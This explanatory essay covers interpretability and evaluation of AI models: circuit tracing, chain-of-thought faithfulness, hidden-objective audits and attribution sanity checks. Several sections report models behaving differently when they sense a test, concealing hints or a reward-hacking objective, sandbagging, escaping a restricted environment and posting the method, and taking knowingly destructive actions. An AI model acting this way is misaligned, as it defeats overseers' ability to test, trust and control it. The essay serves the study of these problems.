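This is a good reply, but developers often skip the external test. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a systematic review, found that only a few studies used data from other institutions. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reports that external validation was uncommon there too, and adds that a model could stay accurate in a new setting while relying on different features. A good external result therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, and the model may be using a new one.

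Passing an external test also doesn't show that a model benefits patients. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, a journal editorial, treats accuracy and patient benefit as needing separate evidence, and calls for prospective validation and attention to subgroups.

### When nobody knows which conditions to vary

External data can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, but only if the shortcut fails there. If two hospitals follow the same national guideline for ordering blood tests, the sepsis model will pass at both. Stress tests depend even more on what the testers think to check. Before Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the copyright tags on the horse photographs, nobody had a reason to cut them out. Researchers have found similar hidden cues in chest X-rays.

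Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Just 20 conditions with two possible values each give 1,048,576 combinations, and testing each combination on 3,000 cases would take more than three billion cases. Testers can reduce the work by varying conditions one or two at a time, but they won't vary a condition that isn't on their list. They therefore need a way to find conditions to add, and this is the strongest reason for someone who trusts only tests to be interested in explanations.

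Tests can't cover conditions that don't exist yet. Ghassemi gives the example of a new disease or a pandemic that suddenly makes a model's predictions wrong. Hospitals have no data to test for this in advance, so they can only monitor the model and be ready to withdraw it.

### Models without a fixed use

London's rule that a system should perform only the tasks it has been validated for is hard to apply to a general-purpose language model. People can ask the same model to summarise a contract, write a program or comment on a rash, and no test set represents all its uses. A hospital can follow the rule in part by validating the model for one task, such as summarising discharge letters, and blocking the others.

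Testing is harder still with agents, which are AI systems that do tasks by operating other software. Afroogh and colleagues point out that agents choose which tools to use and in what order, so combinations can create hazards that testing each model alone would miss. They recommend standard monitoring tools, audit trails that are hard to tamper with, and rules that take effect while the system is running.

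By 2026, evaluators had also reported language models that sometimes behaved differently when their chain of thought included a statement that the situation looked like a test. This undermines the calculation for 3,000 cases, which assumes that test cases resemble real ones. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of real cases but never in one that looks like a test, it will pass all 3,000 tests, and its real failure rate will be ten times the calculated limit. More tests of the same kind would lower the limit without changing the real rate. Testers can make their cases more realistic by using records of actual requests, but they may not know which details still mark a case as a test.

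## The case for looking inside the network

If a language model breaks a rule only when its input doesn't look like a test, testers could search inside the network for whatever tracks that difference, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. More generally, researchers in mechanistic interpretability claim that the factors most worth knowing are quantities the network computes between its input and its decision.

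Input attributions do not show these quantities. When a language model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", an attribution might give high scores to the words "capital" and "Dallas". The scores could be the same whether the network first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had memorised the whole phrase. A user can also ask the model how it got the answer, but its explanation may not be true.

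In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing these intermediate steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

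### From activations to features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of artificial neurons processes the information at each token. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given token.

Single neurons are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. For example, if two neurons have to cover three subjects, legal text might activate the first, medical text the second, and poetry both. Neither neuron would then have a single meaning. If both were active, the text could be a poem or a medical lawsuit, but a poem would be the better guess if texts rarely mix subjects.

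Ameisen and colleagues rely on the same rarity. They train a second network, the cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neuron blocks with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. They call these units features. The procedure has four steps:

1. *Encode.* At each layer, every feature computes a weighted sum of the activations x that reach the neuron block, and outputs zero unless the sum passes a threshold: a = JumpReLU(W_enc · x).
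2. *Decode.* The transcoder predicts the neuron block's output y at layer ℓ from the features of that layer and all earlier layers: ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a_k, for k ≤ ℓ.
3. *Train.* An algorithm adjusts both tables of weights to minimise Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ · (a penalty for active features). A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate imitation.
4. *Label.* Researchers read the texts that activate a feature most strongly, look at which words it promotes, and give it a name.

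The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Researchers name these features after training, whereas Steerling-8B's developers chose many of its concepts beforehand. Names given afterwards can be wrong. Even in arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

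### From features to an attribution graph

To explain one answer, the researchers build a stand-in for the model that uses features in place of the neuron blocks. They add a correction for everything the features fail to reproduce, so the stand-in gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They also freeze the attention pattern, which determines the tokens that each token draws information from. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is then a simple product:

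A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.3, the effect is 0.6. The sum of the effects on a feature determines whether it becomes active. An *attribution graph* is the network of all these effects, from the words of the prompt to the answer.

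Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the features that matter least to the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and these combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the two-step route operates alongside a shortcut.

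The graph describes the stand-in, and the original model may work differently. Each connection is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised the phrase about Dallas would have no such step to replace.

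Some of these checks are weaker evidence than others. The experiments hold part of the network fixed, which guarantees certain effects on other features even if the graph is wrong. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The same method found factors that do not correspond to any word in the prompt. When asked to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. In a sample of 25 other poems, the researchers activated the feature for a chosen word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

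### How the model adds 36 and 59

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One leads from features for "about 36" and "about 60" to a feature for a sum near 92. The other leads from features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The model answers 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it got the answer. Its reply was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in school. The graph for this conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying, so the explanation was plausible but unfaithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts, while its own method of adding developed during training without anyone describing it.

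Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths separately. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the path for the last digit but left the estimate of 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98. It seems to have used the 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the division into two paths, but they don't show that anyone can predict exactly what each path will do.

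The model gave this account on request, after it had answered. A chain of thought, by contrast, comes before the answer, and the model can use it to work the answer out.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues judge that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they acknowledge that this is hard to quantify. All of their published examples are successful cases, and even in those the explanation covers only a small part of what the model does.

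Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the features reproduce the original network, for both Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer research model.

| Measure | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reproducing the neuron blocks' outputs | 21.7% | 11.5% |
| Average number of active features per token | 235 | 88 |
| Same next token with features in place of every neuron block and no correction | Not given | 50% |

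The corrections make each graph's final answer match the model's, but nobody can interpret them. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, corrections accounted for almost everything on the disguised words. The researchers could not trace why the model refused.

The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one token to another. Ameisen's team asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that the model answered B because of a feature active on the tokens after "(B)", but not how the model had identified 1945 as correct. This is a serious gap, because people use multiple-choice questions to test many of a model's abilities. By default, the graphs include only active features, so they can also miss a decision that depends on a feature staying inactive.

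A graph can show the wrong mechanism even when its outputs are right. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a report on a one-week research project, describes a toy network whose true mechanism was known. A cross-layer transcoder replaced the network's chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results. The penalty for active features can encourage this, because the single steps may need fewer of them.

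Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk, and they compared the graphs' predictions with experiments on the original network. The predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors grew over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for broad claims, such as the presence of a "Texas" step, than for the exact effect of changing one feature.

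### Chain of thought as a rival source of reasons

A chain of thought is much easier to obtain than an attribution graph. The model produces one whenever it reasons in writing, and anyone with access to the text can read it. If chains of thought were faithful, many people would not need to look inside the network.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention a hint that changes their answer. Young (2026) describes the test in *Lie to Me* and repeats it with other models. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question without a hint, then again with a hint that favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the experimenter checks whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, tended to be longer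 than faithful ones.

Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned during training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time. Training that rewards only the final answer can evidently teach a model to use a factor without teaching it to report that factor.

Young tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint, which took 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases that he could check from the text, the model switched to the hinted answer. Depending on the model, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Model size explained little of the difference.

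DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes this to his more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. He also scored the same responses in two ways, and the results depended heavily on the definition. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any matching keyword as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three language models.

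| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

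A model can mention the professor but present the professor's answer as its own conclusion. A keyword search counts this as disclosure, although it conceals the professor's influence. The percentages also depend on which switches the hints caused. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and any change in wording can alter an answer, so some switches may have had another cause, leaving the model with no influence to acknowledge.

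Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the information. Some of the gap could instead come from answers that state the chosen option without giving reasons.

Attribution graphs can sometimes show how an unfaithful chain of thought came about. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. When the user suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Suppressing the features involved made it less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning ended at the new suggestion each time. On a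 problem that required the square root of 0.64, which it can compute, the model gave the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

Changing the user's suggestion was enough to reveal that the model's written reasoning depended on it, and this test requires no access to the network's internals. The graph also showed how the model used the suggestion. It did not explain why the model relied on the suggestion, because that part of the computation went through attention.

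Even unfaithful reasoning can be useful to someone who monitors a model. Young cites work by Baker and colleagues, who argue that a chain of thought may help predict dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't describe the computation exactly. A model can use a simple hint without writing about it, but it may need to write out the steps of a long task. A written plan to cheat is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model isn't cheating.

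Anthropic's own reports from 2026 give a reason for this caution. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released with the models in June, reports that Mythos 5 shows significant rates of test awareness and of reasoning about how it will be graded, and that it does not always put these into words. In about 29% of the main behavioural tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test.

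### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

If a model's own account can omit what matters, an audit before release needs other ways to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues created a model with a hidden objective so that auditors could practise on it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores their answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented research about biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

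The model also began to exploit biases it had only read about. For instance, it ended the poems users requested with a rhyme about writing poetry. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, and it did not reveal this objective when asked.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The result shows that people can uncover an objective that a model conceals, but not that they need to look inside the network to do so. The study also introduced a technique that uses only the model's text. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information it was trained to withhold as an assistant.

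Lindsey and colleagues later traced how the objective worked inside the network. They found a feature for the reward-model biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tested. When they presented the same questions outside the conversation format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem. Suppressing this feature and several related ones reduced the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. For a question about law schools, it reduced the share of answers with added advice to call the emergency number from 42% to 6%, and the share with added advice to vote from 56% to 0%.

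These experiments are strong evidence that the features influenced the behaviour. But the researchers already knew the objective, so the experiments don't show that the graphs would have led an uninformed auditor to it. The features were also only part of the explanation, because the model's habit of recommending chocolate relied mainly on other connections, which linked recipes directly to chocolate.

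### Internal tools against simpler ones

People can audit a model blind only once, because afterwards they know its hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore automated the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

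The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had no access to the network's internals. With this tool, another language model wrote many openings of texts, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. The success rates with two similar tools were 53.2% and 51.6%.

Tools that use internal activations did less well, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had received the milder training against confession. They lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points when such models had received the stronger training instead. One tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3% because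 models confessed to faults they did not have.

Features did help in some cases. One model criticised proposed AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with features. With the two best text-based tools, however, the success rate was 15 of 16. Another model had a hidden habit of writing code only to pass the tests. Its features pointed to programming competitions, which was relevant, but the investigator still failed to identify the habit.

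Sheshadri and colleagues point out limits to the comparison. They implanted each behaviour with narrow training, and a fault that develops during ordinary training might be harder to find. Most of the results come from one base model, and a better investigator might make better use of the same internal evidence. Internal tools may therefore still be useful, but anyone who proposes one for an audit should first compare it with careful questioning.

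### What developers found before release

In 2026 Anthropic used evidence from inside its models when assessing them before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless or deceptive actions to complete their tasks. In one test, the model escaped from a restricted environment and posted its method on public websites. Anthropic's tools detected active features related to concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

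*White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes how Anthropic searched training records for such episodes. A program flagged any record in which a relevant feature's activation was in the top 1%. This uncovered attempts to get around security measures, and rule-breaking during which features for guilt were active. Such a threshold can also flag harmless records, so people have to read the flagged records to find out what happened. The program is still useful because it narrows down where to start in far more text than people could read.

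Anthropic also trains language models to describe activations in words. One model writes a description, another tries to rebuild the activation from it, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. An earlier tool of this kind could invent details, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, so Anthropic relied on concepts that appeared consistently across many tokens.

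The most direct use of internal evidence is to suppress the network's representation of being tested and repeat the tests. One Anthropic system card has a chapter on this method that covers behavioural audits, tests of deception and questions about biology. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Opus 4.7, deceptive behaviour rose more sharply than in any earlier model. The company called the result moderately concerning and released the model.

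This experiment addresses the problem that more tests of the same kind can't solve. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress its internal signs of being tested, its ordinary test results probably make it look safer than it is. But suppressing activations can also disturb other parts of the computation. Researchers can suppress unrelated features equally strongly and compare the results to find out how much of the increase in bad behavior comes from this disturbance.

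Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes took destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its analyses of the model's internals indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. If that is right, teaching the model which actions break the rules may not be enough to stop them. A record of the actions alone would not show whether the model had misunderstood the rules or knowingly broken them.

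### Whether internal evidence can clear a model

A feature that reveals a fault gives developers something to investigate and correct. Declaring a model safe because nobody found such a feature is much harder to justify. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would be very likely to miss an important computation, and that finding no problem should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. They call the gaps in their understanding "unacceptably large" for anyone who wants to guarantee that a powerful system is safe.

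Outside critics have similar doubts about the conclusions in system cards. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates how often the model is aware of being tested, and that monitoring the model's chain of thought misses reasoning that never appears in the text. It also points out that most of the AI evaluators came from the same model family, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The critique is that some of the card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, and it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

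Defenders of internal methods can accept all this and still argue that the methods are useful for finding hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues expect it to become harder to guess in advance how more capable models work. Once researchers have used a graph to identify a possible mechanism, a simpler tool may be enough to test it. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced researcher usually gets the overall picture from a successful graph within one or two hours, although checking it can take longer.

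Other studies suggest that questioning a model isn't always enough. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests. They also cite work by Minder and colleagues, who compared a model's activations before and after additional training. An AI investigator given these comparisons identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than investigators that could only question the model.

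## Do attributions report what the network computed?

Researchers who trace a language model's internal steps can check a proposed step by suppressing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Attributions to pixels, words or entries in a patient's record also need checking, because a convincing heat map may have little to do with what the network computed. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out that there are no known correct attributions to check against, since anyone who already knew which factors mattered to the network would have no reason to estimate them. According to Oh, researchers still dispute whether a true explanation exists at all.

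One way to check an attribution is to remove the factors it ranks highest and see whether the decision changes. However, the decision may change only because a photograph full of holes is unlike anything the network saw in training. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on ImageNet by replacing a random 90% of each picture's pixels with the average colour. A network that classified 76.68% of intact pictures correctly managed only 0.5% of the damaged ones. New networks trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy. Missing information therefore explains only about 13 of the 76 points that the original network lost, and the rest of the loss came from the pictures being unfamiliar.

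### Randomising the weights

One way to test an attribution without knowing the correct one is to check for a property that every faithful attribution must have. A network's weights hold what it has learned, so an attribution should change when the weights do. For example, the gradients of the linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ are w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights changes the explanation.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to methods that highlight parts of an image. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network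 trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of the picture. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses neither a network nor training data. A radiologist who saw the outline of a lung in such a map might conclude that the network had examined the lung, even though the map would show the same outline for an untrained network.

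With integrated gradients, a bird was still recognisable in the map after several blocks of the network had random weights, but the signs of the pixels' attributions stopped matching the original almost immediately. The method multiplies the gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so the bright parts of a picture can stand out against a black baseline even if the gradients are noise. Where the map is bright may therefore depend more on the photograph than on the network.

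The test can rule a method out, but it can't show that a method is faithful. A program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, since new weights would give a new map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and reports that passing also depends on how researchers randomise the weights. Every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation, including DeepLIFT. The study suggests that random weights may make the network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. If so, some maps may change because of this noise rather than because the network has lost what it learned.

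### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the unfamiliar pictures by retraining. Their test, called ROAR for "remove and retrain", has the following steps:

1. Use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, and repeat this five times.
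4. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing pixels at random.

If an attribution method ranks pixels well, removing the ones it ranks as most important should make accuracy fall quickly. On three large collections of photographs, plain gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates did far better, one by averaging the squares of the estimates and the other by taking their variance. Averaging the estimates themselves gave worse results than using a single one.

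These results are often uncomfortable for users of integrated gradients, but ROAR has a weakness that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge: the retrained network is not the one that the attribution describes. Their own demonstration on artificial data shows why this matters. Each case consists of 16 numbers, generated by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends only on z, and a is zero for 12 of the 16 numbers, so only four carry information about the label. The noise η affects all 16. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative numbers without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they began removing the other four.

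They regard the fall in accuracy without retraining as misleading, because the 12 numbers contain no information about the label. But the original model probably used them to estimate η and subtract it from the four informative numbers. If so, removing them disrupted a computation the model actually performed. The retrained model could cancel the noise using the remaining four numbers alone. ROAR therefore measures which inputs a network needs for the task, which may differ from the inputs a particular network uses.

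ROAR is also biased towards blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. With integrated gradients, accuracy stayed level until 70% of the pixels were gone, a poor result, while several other methods did well. The paper's own method scored slightly below two methods with smoother maps, but matched them once the researchers blurred its maps. Blurring adds no information about the network, so the higher score can't mean that the maps explain it better. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry attributions, both in ROAR and in a related measure called ROAD.

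This is probably because neighbouring pixels contain almost the same information. If a method removes scattered pixels, a new network can infer their values from the pixels around them. A blurred map removes whole patches, so most of those surrounding pixels are missing too.

### Planting a known cause

Researchers can also change the data so that they know what the network must be using. Suppose they shuffle the labels on a set of chest X-rays, so that nothing in the pictures predicts them, and then add a small mark to every picture whose new label is "pneumonia". If half of the pictures have that label, a network that ignores the mark will get 50% of new pictures right on average, so one that gets 98% right must be using the mark. An attribution that highlights the lungs instead of the mark is wrong, even if it looks sensible to a doctor.

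In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) propose modifying datasets so that the correct attribution is known. They used this approach to test saliency maps, attention weights and rationales, which are the passages a text model selects as the basis for its decision. They found several deficiencies and recommend testing new methods against a known cause before relying on them.

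In an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained models for which a feature was known to matter more to one than to another. For instance, a network trained to name the background of a photograph should depend less on a dog in the foreground than a network trained to name the dog. A method that gives the dog the same importance in both networks has missed this difference. Yang found that some widely used methods were more likely than others to assign importance to unimportant features.

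This test gives the most direct evidence of the three kinds, because it compares the attribution with something the network demonstrably uses. It is less convincing as a guarantee, because a mark in one corner is easy to highlight, unlike the sepia tone of a photograph or an interaction between two blood tests. Also, even if we know that a network needs the mark, we don't know how large the mark's share should be when other factors contribute.

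### When two methods disagree

A developer with an ordinary network has no planted cause to compare attributions with, and different methods often give different attributions. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and calls for principled measures to tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones. Without such a measure, a data scientist may choose a familiar method or the most plausible result. Choosing by plausibility would hide the cases in which the network is doing something unreasonable.

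Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate the network with a simpler function around the case. They differ in which surrounding inputs they consider and how they measure error. Different coefficients for a small and a large neighbourhood can therefore both be correct, as with LIME's range of coefficients for Model A.

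A developer can choose between two attributions by testing what each predicts. Suppose one implies that a normal heart rate would lower this patient's risk by 0.5, and the other implies 0.3. The developer can run the model once with a normal heart rate to see which number matches the change. The other number may still be correct as an average over many patients, but the developer now knows not to use it for this patient.

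Sometimes the disagreement is about whether the explanation concerns the network or the world. Suppose a thermometer reads too high in a warm room, and a separate sensor measures the error. A network estimates the patient's temperature as

f = reading − error

For a reading of 39.0 and an error of 0.8, the estimate is 38.2 degrees. Relative to a baseline reading of 37.0 with no error, the reading contributes +2.0 and the error −0.8. The error is unrelated to whether the patient is ill, but the network has to subtract it from the reading to get the estimate. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. The 12 uninformative numbers in Hooker and colleagues' demonstration are also suppressors.

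*Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that gradients, Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all give importance to suppressors, which are inputs that don't predict the outcome themselves but help the network remove error from other inputs. This could mislead a doctor who wants to know what predicts a fever, but it is the right answer for an engineer who wants to know what would happen if the sensor measuring a suppressor broke, because the network uses that measurement to subtract the error.

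Attributions can also differ between networks that perform equally well. *Signal or noise?* compared networks trained on the same data to classify electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. All were accurate, but the average correlation between their attributions was just 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognising a normal rhythm, which one would expect to depend on only a few parts of the recording.

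The study compares this result with the principle that networks with the same function should get similar attributions. But equally accurate networks can rely on different factors, as the two ventilator networks appeared to, so the differing attributions could both be faithful. The result does undermine using one network's attribution to learn about heart disease. The heat maps were also ambiguous. A highlight on the T-wave, a bump late in each heartbeat, could reflect its height, shape or timing.

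### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot settle

Even an attribution computed without error can fail to answer a user's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the features' shares add up to the full change in output, and linearity means that the attribution for the sum of two functions is the sum of their attributions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, which neural networks easily satisfy. Under these assumptions, a user inferring the model's behaviour from the attribution may do no better than random guessing.

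Even in a network with a single input, an attribution that satisfies completeness may not show how a small change in the input would affect the output. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.1 at the baseline and 0.7 for the patient. Completeness requires the input's share to be 0.6, however the risk varies in between. The risk may still be rising at the patient's value in one network, while in another it may have peaked at 0.9 and be falling. A small increase in the input would then raise the patient's predicted risk in the first network and lower it in the second, although the input's share is 0.6 in both.

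With more than one input, completeness alone fixes only the total of the attributions. Because attributions are linear, adding a function that is flat around the patient but varies elsewhere can change each input's share of that total without changing how the network responds to small changes in the patient's condition. Two networks that respond in opposite ways to such changes can therefore have identical attributions.

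Random guessing has a precise meaning here. Imagine any rule that reads the attribution and declares the risk to be rising or falling. If the attributions are identical, the rule must give the same verdict for both networks:

P(verdict "rising" | risk is rising) = P(verdict "rising" | risk is falling)

Always guessing "rising" gives the right answer for every rising network and the wrong answer for every falling one. Guessing by coin toss gives the right answer half the time for each kind. Reading the attribution more carefully can't improve on this trade-off.

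The theorem concerns the worst case. It doesn't show how often trained networks come in such pairs, and a user who knows more about the network can rule some of them out. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. By definition, a gradient correctly gives the effect of a tiny increase in an input, though it may be useless for a larger one.

The theorem also doesn't rule out direct tests. To find out whether a slightly higher value would raise the patient's risk, a user can run the network once with each value and compare the outputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends this approach of stating the question precisely and then querying the model. Oh similarly favours methods designed for a particular task, and doesn't see the theorem as a reason to abandon post-hoc explanation.

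In the hospital example, a doctor who has only the shares of 0.3 and 0.4 can't tell Model A from Model B, so can only guess whether a fast heart rate alone would set off the alarm. The doctor would find out by running the model once on a patient with only that sign.

### When a local explanation narrows down the behaviour

The guarantees that make an explanation informative are the subject of Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, an earlier version of their paper on simple functions. For a class of functions F, the Rademacher complexity that they use as their measure is

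R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here the xᵢ are n random cases and each σᵢ is +1 or −1, decided by a coin toss. An explanation is informative if it lowers R.

For gradients, the developer has to guarantee that the slope is limited and that it can't change quickly. If the slope changes by at most β per unit, then for a change of h in one input

|f(x + h) − f(x) − g·h| ≤ β·h²/2

where g is the gradient. Suppose a patient's risk is 0.30, the gradient is 0.004 per heartbeat per minute, and β is 0.0001. If the heart rate rises by 10, the risk must be between 0.335 and 0.345, so the alarm at 0.35 stays silent. If it rises by 50, the risk is between 0.375 and 0.625. The alarm will certainly sound, but the doctor can no longer say much about the risk itself. A limit on the slope alone wouldn't be enough. It would cap how far the risk could move, but knowing the gradient at one point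 would not tighten the cap.

A developer who can't guarantee this for the whole network can guarantee it for inputs near a particular case. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation locally stable. It comes with a radius and a limit on how fast the explanation changes within it, so a doctor can use the calculation above for changes that stay inside the radius.

| Explanation | Informative if | Not informative if |
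|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The slope is limited and can't change quickly | The network could be any differentiable function |
| SHAP | The model is a decision tree of limited depth | The tree could have any depth |
| Anchor, a rule such as "heart rate above 110 leads to an alarm" | The rule has no exceptions, or the tree's depth is limited | The rule has exceptions and the tree could have any depth |
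| Counterfactual | No closer input would change the decision, or the tree's depth is limited | The search only returns some input with a different decision, and the model could be any continuous function |

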